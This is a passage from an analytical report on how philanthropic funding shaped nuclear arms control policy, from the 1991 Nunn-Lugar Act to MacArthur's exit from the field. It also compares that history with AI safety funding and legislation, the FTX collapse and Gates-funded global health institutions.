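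With this money, John Steinbruner of Brookings worked with Carter, Perry and others on an approach they called cooperative security, in which the United States and the Soviet Union would be more open about their nuclear materials and cut their arsenals together. The approach seemed unlikely to appeal to many politicians while the Cold War lasted. But as the Soviet Union weakened, the same researchers could apply it to the new risk that a country with about 27,000 nuclear weapons might break up.

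The foundations also paid for experts and politicians to spend time together. Carnegie and W. Alton Jones supported a series of dinners in Washington, and Carnegie and MacArthur supported weeklong seminars for members of Congress and scholars. Carter and Perry later recalled that they had often met Senators Sam Nunn, a Democrat, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, at Carnegie's meetings. An evaluator in 1988 would have found no laws that had resulted from such meetings.

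In 1991 Carter and his Harvard colleagues finished a study called *Soviet Nuclear Fission*. It explained how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons, which already had many weaknesses, could break down if republics seceded or civil order collapsed. It recommended that the United States pay to help keep the weapons safe. Carter later said that at this point he and his colleagues had no audience of people in power who shared their concern.

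### Twelve days in November 1991

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried and failed to overthrow the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. Shortly afterwards Nunn attended an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest, where a participant invited him to Moscow to meet Gorbachev. Nunn came home convinced that the United States had to help the Soviets keep control of their weapons.

He worked with Les Aspin, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee and wanted to send humanitarian aid. Their combined plan would have used defence money to provide food and other relief, store and dismantle weapons, convert arms factories, and house retired missile officers. The White House gave it little support, and many in Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy.

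| Date in 1991 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late October to 15 November | Four Soviet officials and analysts visit Washington and ask for help with storing and dismantling weapons |
| 13 November | Nunn and Aspin withdraw their plan |
| 19 November | Hamburg brings Carter, Perry and Steinbruner to meet Nunn and Lugar. Carter presents the Harvard study, then stays behind to draft a bill with the senators' staff |
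| 21 November | Carter repeats his briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators |
| 22 November | Nunn and Lugar publish a column in *The Washington Post* |
| 25 November | The Senate passes their amendment by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it into law |

The Senate had voted for $500 million, but the Nunn-Lugar Act as signed let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. Senators Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen Senate opinion change so abruptly.

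The participants remember some details differently. Carter and Perry put the Senate vote on 28 November, and accounts differ on whether the 19 November meeting was in Nunn's office or Lugar's. These slips are harmless, but donors make them too. In *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking*, the MacArthur Foundation says that its experts began discussing cooperative security with Nunn and Lugar at a gathering "around 1992" and that these discussions led to the programme, but the law was already in force by 1992.

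### Whether the law would have passed anyway

Soskis points out that the Nunn-Aspin plan works somewhat like the control in an experiment. It failed, the senators heard Carter's briefing, and then a similar bill passed. This is better evidence than most donors get, but the briefing wasn't the only thing that changed in those twelve days. Nunn had gained a prominent Republican ally. The new bill concentrated on nuclear weapons and left out some of the items that looked most like foreign aid, such as housing for Soviet officers. Congress was also about to adjourn for the year, so senators who wanted to act had to do so quickly.

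The Soviet visitors may have mattered as much as Carter. Viktor Mikhailov, the deputy minister of atomic energy, told a group of senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its weapons, and asked them for help. Soskis relies heavily on Sara Kutchesfahani's doctoral research on the act, which found that the Soviets did more than anyone else to convey a sense of crisis. Lugar later wrote something similar. A Soviet minister's admission that his own government couldn't cope was harder for senators to dismiss as alarmist than a Harvard professor's warning.

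Nunn and Lugar were already worried about Soviet weapons before they saw the Harvard study, and their staff were working on a similar plan. Many of the new bill's provisions had been in the Nunn-Aspin plan. So the study can't have given Nunn the basic idea, although it may have given him details and a stronger argument. Soskis could not establish how much of the study's content went into the act. He also leaves open whether Harvard and Stanford would have paid for some of this research without the foundations.

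However, the rival explanations aren't fully independent of the foundations. Carnegie and MacArthur supported the Aspen Institute's seminars for members of Congress, and Nunn got his invitation to Moscow at an Aspen conference, though Soskis does not say who paid for that conference. Two of the four Soviet visitors came from a Moscow institute that took part in a research consortium Carnegie supported. If we credit the visitors or Nunn's own travels instead of Carter's briefing, we may still be crediting the foundations' earlier work on contacts between the two countries.

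Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a similar bill without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. Speed seemed crucial because the Soviet Union dissolved in late December. If the bill had failed, Congress could not have tried again until 1992, when Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan all had Soviet weapons on their territory. But the law allowed the Pentagon to spend money and did not itself secure any warheads. A Cato Institute critique from the 1990s argued that the programme had become a bureaucracy and had so far done relatively little. A few months' delay in Congress might therefore have delayed work at the weapons sites by less time, or not at all.

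The evidence is strongest for what Hamburg did on 19 November. Participants told Kutchesfahani that Hamburg's personal relationships brought the experts and senators together. One of Carter's former colleagues said that Congress might have lacked content for its bill without the Harvard study, and that the researchers could never have turned their ideas into law without the senators. He added that the two sides might never have connected without their earlier relationships. A donor to a young field would most like to know about the long-term grants that built this one, but the evidence for those is weakest, because Soskis's sources mention them without explaining how they shaped the field.

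Scott Kohler, who wrote a case study of the act, thinks it would be a gross oversimplification to say that the grants led directly to the law. Donors improved the senators' chance of acting in time, but nobody can say whether by five percentage points or fifty.

### The experts who ran the programme

The foundations continued their work after the vote. In March 1992 Carnegie paid for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. The senators then persuaded Congress to add factory conversion and officers' housing, which the first act had omitted, so the narrow bill became a first step towards the larger one.

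Under President Bill Clinton, Perry became secretary of defence and Carter became the assistant secretary responsible for the programme. Laura Holgate, Carter's assistant at Harvard, later ran it as a deputy assistant secretary, according to the U.S. Department of War. Teles described something similar among conservative lawyers, whose network supplied both arguments and people for government jobs. But the arms controllers were few enough that the same people could write a study and later run the programme it recommended.

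By Lugar's count, the programme had eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads, 768 intercontinental missiles, 32 nuclear submarines and 960 metric tons of chemical weapons by December 2009. This makes the Cato critique look premature. The programme doesn't deserve all the credit, since Russia had agreed to scrap some of these weapons under arms control treaties and would probably have dismantled others as they aged. Even so, the law had physical results, which is rare for a policy that began as a university study.

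### What the nuclear freeze campaign changed

The nuclear freeze campaign sought mass public support. In 1980 the researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The proposal was simple to understand, and in June 1982 several hundred thousand people, perhaps a million, demonstrated in New York.

Neither government adopted the freeze. But Knopf (2018) reports in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, drawing on his earlier research on protest and American arms control policy, that the campaign pushed President Ronald Reagan's administration into talks earlier than it had intended. Reagan had wanted to finish a large build-up of nuclear weapons before he negotiated. Officials also had to work out their own proposals faster to have something to bring to the talks.

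Knopf found a similar effect in the 1950s. President Dwight Eisenhower was open to arms control but had other priorities, such as his plan for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Protests against radioactive fallout, at home and abroad, led his administration to put a nuclear test ban at the top of its agenda. These protesters got a specific proposal onto the agenda, whereas the freeze campaign mainly got the government to act on the danger of nuclear war.

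Once serious negotiations began, protesters had little influence over the details. They could be useful again at the end, when a president needed the Senate to approve a treaty. Knopf took part in the freeze campaign as a student, so he may have hoped to find that it mattered, but his finding that the protesters didn't get their main demand doesn't look like wishful thinking. It is harder to separate the effects of the American campaign from those of the protests in Western Europe at the same time, which put pressure on Reagan's allies.

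Experts and protesters seem to have been good at different things. Protesters could push a reluctant president to start negotiating, but they couldn't write the treaty. Carter could help draft a bill in an afternoon only because a crisis had already made senators want one. The two routes also helped each other. Carnegie said it began its nuclear programme partly in response to the public discussion of nuclear war, which was loudest during the freeze campaign. The marches may therefore have helped to fund the experts who were ready in 1991, although the marchers weren't asking for that.

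### MacArthur's programme when the window was closed

Success stories like the Nunn-Lugar Act can't show how often such funding fails. A later MacArthur programme, Nuclear Challenges, is useful because the foundation paid for an evaluation while things were going badly. Between October 2014 and June 2020, it made 228 grants worth $100.8 million to 88 organizations. Its very ambitious goal was for countries to stop producing highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials for nuclear weapons, and to eliminate their existing stocks.

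MacArthur expected this to happen in stages. Grantees would first develop proposals, brief officials and keep rival governments talking, which would help stabilize the "nuclear regime" (the treaties and habits that restrain nuclear weapons) by 2025. Governments could then negotiate a global agreement by 2030. After Donald Trump won the 2016 election, the foundation put more of its money into protecting the regime but kept the same plan.

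Gienapp, Chew and colleagues assessed the programme for the evaluation firm ORS Impact in *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020). They interviewed and surveyed grantees, officials and outside experts, analysed what members of Congress said about nuclear issues, and used a scorecard of members' actions on those issues. The evaluation had no comparison group, and the team says it would be hard to isolate the effect of MacArthur's grants. Grantees had reason to describe their work as influential, although officials confirmed some of their accounts.

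The first stage worked. Grantees produced many credible proposals, which reached congressional staff and officials in several departments. When American and Russian officials stopped talking to each other about nuclear issues, grantees arranged unofficial meetings between retired officers and diplomats.

There were also some small national gains:

- **South Carolina.** The US government was building a plant to turn surplus weapons plutonium into reactor fuel. Grantees had argued for years that this was dangerous and that there were better ways to dispose of the plutonium. The government closed the project in 2018.
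- **Submarines.** American submarines run on highly enriched uranium. From 2016 Congress spent $5 million a year on research into a safer fuel, and $10 million in 2019, despite resistance from the navy.
- **Japan.** In 2015 one grantee noticed that a nuclear agreement between Japan and the United States would soon be open to renegotiation, and began pressing for a smaller Japanese plutonium stockpile. In 2018 Japan's government publicly accepted for the first time that it needed to reduce the stockpile.

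The South Carolina case shows how hard it is to credit grantees with these gains. By 2014 the plant's projected cost had risen from $1.5 billion to $30 billion, which was a good reason to cancel it regardless of any worry about nuclear weapons. Grantees may have supplied the argument that officials used, or the alternative that made cancellation easier. The government then planned to make plutonium cores for bombs at the same site, so the victory was mixed for the grantees.

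MacArthur also paid for 18 fellows in Congress, much as AI safety donors pay for Horizon fellows. Senators who had hosted a fellow introduced 13 of the 15 nuclear bills in the Senate in the most recent Congress. The fellows may not be the reason, because senators who already care about nuclear weapons are more likely to want a nuclear fellow. Gienapp and colleagues make the same point about resolutions in the House, where hosts might have acted without their fellows' help.

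On the larger goal, the team found no evidence that the regime was becoming stable enough. It was considerably weaker than when the programme began, because the United States had left several agreements, including the Iran nuclear deal. Nuclear issues made up less than 1% of what members of Congress said in public. Grantees did well when officials were already considering a decision, but they could rarely get a subject onto the agenda. Some officials complained that grantees misunderstood the congressional calendar and brought their advice at the wrong time. This is a serious complaint because the approach depends on good timing, but donors could help address it.

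The MacArthur Foundation warns that the evaluation judged only the foundation's own strategy and deadlines, and that readers should not use it to judge the nuclear field or the grantees in general. That is fair, but the contrast with 1991 is still informative. MacArthur's $5 million grant to Brookings contributed to a bigger change than any the evaluators could trace to the later $100.8 million. The later grantees were probably not much worse at their jobs, but they faced a president who distrusted international agreements, whereas the collapsing Soviet Union was asking for help when Nunn and Lugar acted.

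We also can't tell from the evaluation whether the money was wasted, because the proposals might still become useful. This defence is a bit too convenient, since supporters of any failing programme can say its opportunity hasn't come yet. A stricter donor would ask whether the proposals are still up to date, whether officials still return the experts' calls, and what event would make anyone want the proposals.

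When the evaluators finished, they were unsure whether New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, would survive. The two countries extended it for five years in early 2021, under Joe Biden, but it expired in February 2026 with no replacement. Vladimir Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but Trump said he would rather have experts work on a better treaty. If he or a later president tries to negotiate one, the government will need people who know how to count and inspect warheads. MacArthur had wound down its nuclear funding and stopped paying for such people by the time New START expired (Inside Philanthropy, *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding*).

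### The proposals that entered state AI laws

AI safety donors have also paid for expertise before anyone in government asked for it. New laws are a good test of whether that expertise was useful, because legislators have to agree on a text to pass one. Legislators in two states did so in 2025.

California's law grew out of a failed bill. In 2024 Scott Wiener, then a state senator, introduced a bill, co-sponsored by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, to set safety rules for developers of the most advanced models. It would have required them to be able to shut a model down and, later, to hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. They recommended more openness about safety, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener wrote a new bill that broadly followed their advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025,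 a year after the veto.

The new law requires the largest developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had promoted such frameworks since 2023, and several leading companies had already adopted them voluntarily. New York's RAISE Act contains similar requirements. The governor signed it in December 2025, after negotiations that brought it closer to California's law.

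So when legislators wanted a rule, researchers had one ready that companies had already tried, which made it much easier to pass. The law also changed less as a result, because it mostly required companies to do what the more careful ones were already doing. The shutdown and audit requirements, which would have changed more, did not survive. As with Nunn and Aspin's plan, the broader version failed and its sponsor got a narrower one through soon afterwards. Nunn and Lugar added much of what was missing a year later, but nobody has yet done that in California.

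### The federal draft that traded safety rules for preemption

In mid-2026 two members of the House, the Democrat Lori Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte, released a draft of nearly 300 pages called the Great American AI Act. In *The Flood*, Leicht describes what each side would have gained from it. Safety advocates would have got a federal version of the most ambitious state laws, with stronger enforcement and more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models. The industry would have got preemption, meaning the federal law would override many state laws on AI development.

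Prominent AI safety groups rejected the draft, saying that preemption made it unacceptable. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group connected to Public First, ran advertisements against Trahan. The advertisements did not mention the draft's safety rules and linked preemption to murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children.

Leicht thinks the groups made two tactical choices. They expect a later deal to be better than this one, because states keep passing laws and voters keep getting more worried. They are also committed to the alliance that defeated the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws. Its members include labour unions, child safety groups and right-wing populists, most of whom would never give up state laws in exchange for rules about catastrophic risks.

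Leicht considers both choices reasonable but damaging. A politician who cares about catastrophic risks and is willing to compromise may now expect an attack from the people who should be most grateful. Leicht says he liked the draft, and he doesn't name any legislator the campaign scared off. He also admits that the bill was very unlikely to pass, so the groups may have given up little by opposing it. But they could have opposed it without using dead children to attack one of the few legislators who had tried to write their rules into federal law.

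The events of 1991 offer some support to both sides. The defeat of the Nunn-Aspin plan didn't prevent a better version from passing, so rejecting a first draft doesn't have to be a disaster. But Nunn succeeded the second time by bringing in Lugar and dropping the parts that other senators disliked most. The safety groups would have trouble doing the same, because the industry's supporters most dislike the survival of state laws, which is the one thing the groups' allies agree on. Carter had no such allies to satisfy. He was there to explain a problem, and according to his former colleague he did not arrive with a particular programme to promote.

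Leicht wants donors to fund more separate organizations, so that a Republican who worries about China and a Democrat who distrusts technology companies could each hear a case for safety from someone they trust. Carnegie's meetings did this on a small scale, since Nunn and Lugar both already knew the experts. New groups would also disagree with each other in public, which Leicht welcomes because he thinks the field hasn't settled on what to ask for. In 1991, by contrast, Carter had a specific recommendation, and the senators' staff could start drafting the same day.

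The safety groups' belief that their position will improve with time is also hard to reconcile with their warnings that dangerous AI may be only a few years away. If those warnings are right, waiting for a better federal law could leave the country without one when dangerous AI arrives. But the California and New York laws bind the largest developers in the meantime, and a weak federal law that overrode them could be very hard to undo.

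## What happens when a field's main funder leaves

The experts whom donors keep ready for a policy window need salaries even when no window is open. In nuclear arms control, much of that money came from the MacArthur Foundation. In early 2021 the foundation announced that it would stop funding nuclear work, and five years later other donors had not fully replaced its funding.

Relying on one patron has advantages while a field is growing. A foundation that supplies a third of the field's money can pay for a research centre, the fellowships that staff it and the meetings where its scholars get to know officials, without waiting for other donors to agree. The Koch seminars moved money to new problems faster than the Democracy Alliance for much the same reason. A big patron can also afford large multi-year grants with few conditions, which let a group hire good people and try things that may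 fail.

When a field's main funder leaves, all its grantees seek money at the same time from the same few remaining donors. A group that loses its only large grant may have to close even if the field has lost just a tenth of its income. Experts who have found other careers may not return when funding recovers.

### Why MacArthur left

Foundations had been leaving the nuclear field long before 2021. *University-Government-Foundation Collaboration on Arms Control and Security Policy in the United States* (Evangelista, 2025) describes the 1970s and 1980s as a golden age of foundation support that faded after the Cold War. *Reclaiming Relevance* (Persbo and Seyle, 2025) cites a MacArthur vice-president's count of foundations making grants in international security, which fell from 75 in 1984 to 25 in 1994. The W. Alton Jones and Ford foundations withdrew in the 2000s. Each departure increased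 MacArthur's share of the remaining money, even when MacArthur gave no more than before.

The MacArthur Foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* reports that the foundation made nearly 2,000 nuclear grants over four decades, worth about $550 million. Joan Rohlfing, president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that MacArthur had supported, said the foundation estimated that it provided around 45% of philanthropic funding for civil society groups working on nuclear issues, mainly in the United States.

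Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, who ran the nuclear programme, wrote that they "did not see a line of sight" to its goals in the time available. The 2020 evaluation had been discouraging, though the MacArthur Foundation says its board also considered several other inputs.

This explains why MacArthur dropped its plan, but not why it left the field, since it could have kept many of the same grantees and chosen a less ambitious goal. Rohlfing thinks the nuclear field lost its largest funder partly because of staff changes at the foundation. A new president was reviewing its priorities, its lead nuclear officer had just left for another foundation, and nobody remained who would argue for the programme. Rohlfing wasn't involved in the decision and says she can't speak for MacArthur.

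### What grantees got before the money stopped

MacArthur gave its grantees more warning than many funders do. Kalionzes and Schlater explain in *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls* that MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave the field, chose its last grants in June 2022 and planned to make its final payments at the end of 2023. The grantees' projects ended in mid-2024.

The notice was less useful to groups that didn't know how much more funding they would get. John Tierney, a former congressman who ran the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, wrote that his contacts at MacArthur told him in late spring that the foundation was leaving the field. The Center was losing its largest grant, worth $335,000 a year, and he did not yet know whether it would get any of the final money.

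The MacArthur Foundation made 52 final grants worth $30 million. It paid for a last evaluation by ORS Impact, which had assessed the earlier programme, and published a summary, *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024). The evaluation covered nearly $26 million of these grants. About half of this, $12.8 million, went to ten established organizations that the rest of the field depended on. Most of the other half paid for new people to enter the field, research that challenged the theory of nuclear deterrence, and work on the security risks of nuclear power.

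Recruiting new people just before a large cut in funding was an odd choice. A few grantees told the evaluators that women and people of colour who had recently joined the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions. MacArthur had wanted to make the field more diverse, and its exit probably undid some of that work.

All ten established organizations tried to raise money elsewhere, and nearly half found some. Most still worried about keeping up their current work. A couple thought that they or the whole field were in crisis, and a couple were confident about the future. The evaluators called this "good progress", the highest rating on their scale. That seems generous, since more than half had found no replacement money. The interviews ended in July 2024, around the time the grants ended, which was too early to see which groups would shrink or close.

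MacArthur's staff concluded from the process that a funder should plan the end of a programme from the start and announce it unambiguously. They also advised the remaining foundations to keep coordinating with each other.

### How large the gap was

The yearly loss to a field is what the departing funder used to give, minus what new funders add. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) estimates the loss from MacArthur's departure, using data from the Peace and Security Funders Group, an association of donors. Private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear issues, of which MacArthur gave about $15 million. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, expected to start giving about $10 million a year. Once MacArthur's final grants ran out, the field's yearly income would therefore fall by about $5 million, or 11%, to $42 million.

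But $15 million is 32% of $47 million, well below the 45% Rohlfing reported. The two figures probably cover different grants and years. Other evidence suggests that MacArthur gave more than Toma's average. Inside Philanthropy puts MacArthur's giving at around $20 million a year from 2015, and the 228 grants in MacArthur's 2020 evaluation total about $17.5 million a year. The table keeps Toma's figures for the whole field and for Longview and changes only MacArthur's.

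| Basis for MacArthur's giving | Amount per year | Share of $47 million | Gap after Longview's $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toma's average for 2014–2020 | $15 million | 32% | $5 million |
| The 228 grants, spread evenly | $17.5 million | 37% | $7.5 million |
| Inside Philanthropy's figure | $20 million | 43% | $10 million |
| The 45% share that Rohlfing reported | $21 million | 45% | $11 million |

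The gap is very sensitive to the starting figure. The highest estimate of MacArthur's giving is 40% above the lowest, but it more than doubles the gap, because Longview's contribution stays the same. (An opinion piece, The Hill's *Why nuclear arms control is dead*, put the loss at $10 million a year. That was the rate of MacArthur's final grants, which were smaller than its earlier ones.)

Toma warned that the totals alone were misleading. MacArthur supported several groups that had few other major funders, and Longview had no obligation to choose the same ones. Even if a new donor gives exactly as much as the old one, some of the old grantees have to close if the money goes to different groups.

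Toma thought some groups perhaps should merge or close when their main funder leaves. In her experience, funders keep favourite organizations alive for years without giving them enough to do their work well, and an exit can push such groups to merge or close. She had once closed an organization herself and knew it wasn't easy. But the groups most likely to survive an exit are those with other donors, whether or not their work is better.

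### Nuclear funding up to 2026

Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* puts total philanthropic funding at about $45 million a year worldwide, with less than half going to the work most relevant to preventing a catastrophe. It also says that other donors never fully replaced MacArthur's money. Without adjusting for inflation, the total is slightly higher than Toma expected and only 4% below the old level. But prices have risen roughly 30% since the middle of the period she studied, so the money buys about a quarter less. Longview doesn't explain how it calculated the total, and it has an interest in showing donors that the field needs them.

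Yearly funding totals are unreliable. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a play-money prediction market, cites figures from the funders' database of $83.7 million in 2018 and only $27.2 million in 2021. These numbers are second-hand, and the 2021 figure may have been incomplete. Still, a few large multi-year grants could cause swings like this, which makes it hard to tell a bad year from a lasting decline.

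The largest private funder is now the Carnegie Corporation. In April 2025 it started a consortium with Longview, Founders Pledge, the peacebuilding organization PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. The consortium promised up to $10.2 million over two years (Carnegie Corporation of New York, *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced by Carnegie Corporation*, 2025), or about $5 million a year, which happens to match the gap Toma identified. But up to $4 million of it was Carnegie's, and Toma had already counted Longview's future giving, so much of the consortium's money may not have been new.

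The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first round and gave $5.44 million to 12 projects, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at more than $68 million, so the consortium covered about 8% of that amount. On the same day, Carnegie Corporation of New York's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded by Carnegie Corporation* (2026) listed grants to 20 organizations. About $3 million of the $8.2 million was Carnegie's share of the consortium's projects. Counting that share only once, the two announcements total about $10.7 million rather than $13.6 million.

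Members of the consortium review applications together, but each decides what to fund, and they can match each other's money. Persbo and Seyle, who both work for PAX sapiens, point out that this lets a new donor join without handing over control. It also means a project doesn't depend on one foundation's opinion. But the first round paid for particular projects, such as a series of wargames about limited nuclear strikes, whereas MacArthur had given its core grantees money they could spend on anything, including salaries between projects.

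Toma predicted with "very high confidence" that MacArthur's exit would cause a massive and perhaps irreversible loss of experts. The 500 applications suggest that plenty of people still want to do this work. But they came from all over the world, and we can't tell from them how many experienced people in Washington have left. Someone would have to track the staff of MacArthur's former grantees to find that out.

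### Why conservative lawyers survived Olin's closure

The John M. Olin Foundation also left a field it had helped to build, but it had planned its exit from early on. John Olin wanted the foundation to spend all its money within a generation of his death because he feared that later trustees would abandon his views. He died in 1982, and the foundation made its last grants in 2005, after giving away about $370 million. Conservative legal organizations continued to operate without it.

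Olin's grantees had two decades' notice that its funding would end, which helped them find other donors. Its law and economics centres were also cheap to keep going, because an endowment only had to cover extras such as research grants and seminars, not the professors' salaries. Harvard's centre still has Olin's name.

MacArthur could not have done the same for arms control with its final grants. If an endowment pays out 4% a year, replacing Tierney's grant of $335,000 permanently would take about $8.4 million. Replacing the $15 million a year in Toma's estimate would take $375 million, more than twelve times what MacArthur spent on its exit. One grantee proposed to endow a nuclear policy fellowship with its last award, as Chang and colleagues report, but such an award can sustain little more than a single fellowship.

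The biggest difference was probably how people earned their living. Members of the Federalist Society worked as lawyers, judges and professors, so they could keep paying to attend its debates whatever happened to foundation grants. An expert on counting warheads has few employers to choose from outside government, and many of those employers depend on grants. Conservative lawyers also still had other patrons, including the Scaife foundations and business interests that often benefited from their arguments.

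Olin's departure is only one case, and the timing was lucky. In the year it closed, a Republican president had two Supreme Court seats to fill. MacArthur's last payments, by contrast, came while Russia was fighting in Ukraine and most arms control talks had stopped. We can't tell how well Olin's careful planning would have worked in those conditions.

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would also close on a set date, 31 December 2045, after spending about $200 billion over twenty years. It had previously planned to close two decades after its founders' deaths. Grantees have plenty of notice, but hardly any other private donor could replace roughly $10 billion a year. Governments are the only plausible successors for most of this work.

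### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

AI safety has already lost a large funder without notice. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, launched the FTX Future Fund in February 2022. In June, Toma's paper praised his understanding of political power. By September the fund had committed about $160 million to AI safety, pandemic prevention and other causes. In November FTX went bankrupt with billions of dollars of its customers' money missing, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The fund's whole team resigned and warned that the fund probably couldn't pay many of the grants it had promised.

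Even grantees that had already received their money could have to return it, because a bankrupt company's managers can try to recover past payments for its creditors. Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects connected to AI safety, agreed to return about $27 million, everything it had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. Like MacArthur's grantees, Bankman-Fried's had to replace future income, but some also risked having to repay money they might already have spent.

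Moskovitz, the field's main funder, was poorly placed to help the stranded grantees because much of his fortune was in Meta shares, which lost nearly two-thirds of their value in 2022. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in this area while it decided how much more selective to be, though it invited some of those grantees to apply for help.

AI safety nevertheless recovered quickly, helped by the release of ChatGPT less than three weeks after the bankruptcy. The field survived losing its second-largest source of new money, but its largest patron stayed and public interest rose, so we can't infer from this episode whether the field could survive losing that patron.

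### How much AI safety depends on Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, has itself argued that the field relies on it too much. Its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) describes funding from Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures as "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy but doesn't give a percentage. It says donors gave roughly $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. This implies that AI safety and security received $450 million to $750 million.

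That is surprisingly high, given that the $330 million Campos and Schiff count from Open Philanthropy by 2023 is only about $40 million a year. If Coefficient was still giving at that rate in 2024, it supplied less than a tenth of the total, and funding was hardly concentrated. Either its grants must have grown a lot, or the larger figure must include work that Campos and Schiff would leave out. Its share could be well over half under a narrow definition of the field and much smaller under a broad one.

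Newer funding is just as hard to compare. Humanity AI, a coalition of ten foundations led by MacArthur and the Omidyar Network, started in October 2025 and plans to spend $500 million over five years. Transformer has reported that Anthropic employees say they will give away billions, and the company's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth.

| Estimate | Whose money | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
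| $330 million by 2023 | Open Philanthropy | All its AI safety grants up to that year |
| $450–750 million in 2024 | All philanthropic donors | "AI safety and security", implied by Coefficient Giving's comparison with climate |
| $500 million over five years | Humanity AI | AI's effects on democracy, education, work, culture and security |
| Billions, with no fixed date | Anthropic founders and employees | Promised gifts to any cause |

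Adding these up would overstate the money available for AI safety advocacy as defined here. Humanity AI plans to spend $100 million a year, but much of it will go to subjects such as education and the arts, which do little for that advocacy. Anthropic's employees may prefer to give to global health or animal welfare. If they gave away $2 billion and a tenth of it went to AI safety, the field would get $200 million.

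### Coefficient's case for more funders

Coefficient Giving has practical reasons for wanting other funders in the field. Good Ventures declines some grants that Coefficient considers excellent, such as some to certain conservative groups that work on AI policy. Such groups also gain credibility from conservative donors, just as European groups do from European donors. Coefficient also admits that it makes mistakes. It was slow to see that advances in AI had made technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that a smaller fund had already moved into that area.

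Many grantees also want only a minority of their money to come from any single source. Suppose a group wants Good Ventures to supply no more than half of its budget. If other donors give it $1 million, Good Ventures can give as much as $1 million too, so each outside dollar lets the group accept another from Good Ventures. Coefficient presents this as a benefit to new donors. But if an outside donor leaves and the group loses $400,000, it must also give up $400,000 from Good Ventures or break its rule.

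Because of these advantages, Coefficient thinks it can usually offer other donors grants that do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal grants. It gives no calculation for this estimate, and it would like more donors to take its advice. It already advises more than 20 individual donors in this field. These donors protect grantees if Good Ventures leaves, but they offer little protection if Coefficient misjudges a group, because they may all turn it down for the same reason. Longview and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund are a better safeguard against that because they give advice independently of Coefficient.

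The donors' fortunes are connected as well. Tallinn led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, Moskovitz also invested in it, and the employees who plan to give hold Anthropic shares. If the value of AI companies fell sharply, the field's old and new donors would lose money at the same time, as Bankman-Fried and Moskovitz did in 2022. Humanity AI's foundations aren't tied to a single company in this way, so their money is more useful as insurance against such a fall, even if little of it goes to severe risks.

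AI safety researchers would probably find new jobs more easily than nuclear experts if the grants stopped. Many have skills that AI companies pay very well for, so they resemble Olin's lawyers in this respect. But a law professor could keep making the same arguments after Olin closed, whereas a researcher who moves from an independent testing group to an AI company can no longer test that company's models as an outsider. Policy staff who draft bills and brief legislators would have a harder time, because companies that hire them may want a different bill.

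## How Gates money built global health institutions

When the MacArthur Foundation stopped funding nuclear arms control, most of its grantees could turn only to other foundations. The Gates Foundation has often tried to avoid this problem by paying to start an institution and then persuading governments to provide most of its funding. If governments agree, the cause gets far more money than a foundation could give, and the institution may outlive its founder. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, is the clearest case, and economists have studied its effects more carefully than donors can usually expect.

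The foundation also influences health policy by giving money to the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, for purposes the foundation chooses, and by paying for many of the statistics that governments use to compare diseases.

### From a founding grant to government pledges

In the 1990s vaccination rates in poor countries stopped rising, and vaccines that rich countries already used were slow to reach them. UN agencies, foundations and vaccine companies had set up the Children's Vaccine Initiative in 1990 to deal with such problems. *Effective Foreign Aid* (Shastry and Tortorice, 2021) says it made little progress because its partners could not settle their disagreements. Gavi replaced it in 2000. *The World of Immunization* lists Gavi's founders as the Gates Foundation, WHO, the World Bank and UNICEF, the UN children's agency.

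The foundation's $750 million, spread over five years, let Gavi offer countries vaccines without waiting for governments to agree on who would pay. Britain contributed in 2000, and Denmark, Norway, Sweden, the Netherlands and the United States soon followed. By 2005 Gavi had $1.67 billion in donations, about half of it from governments.

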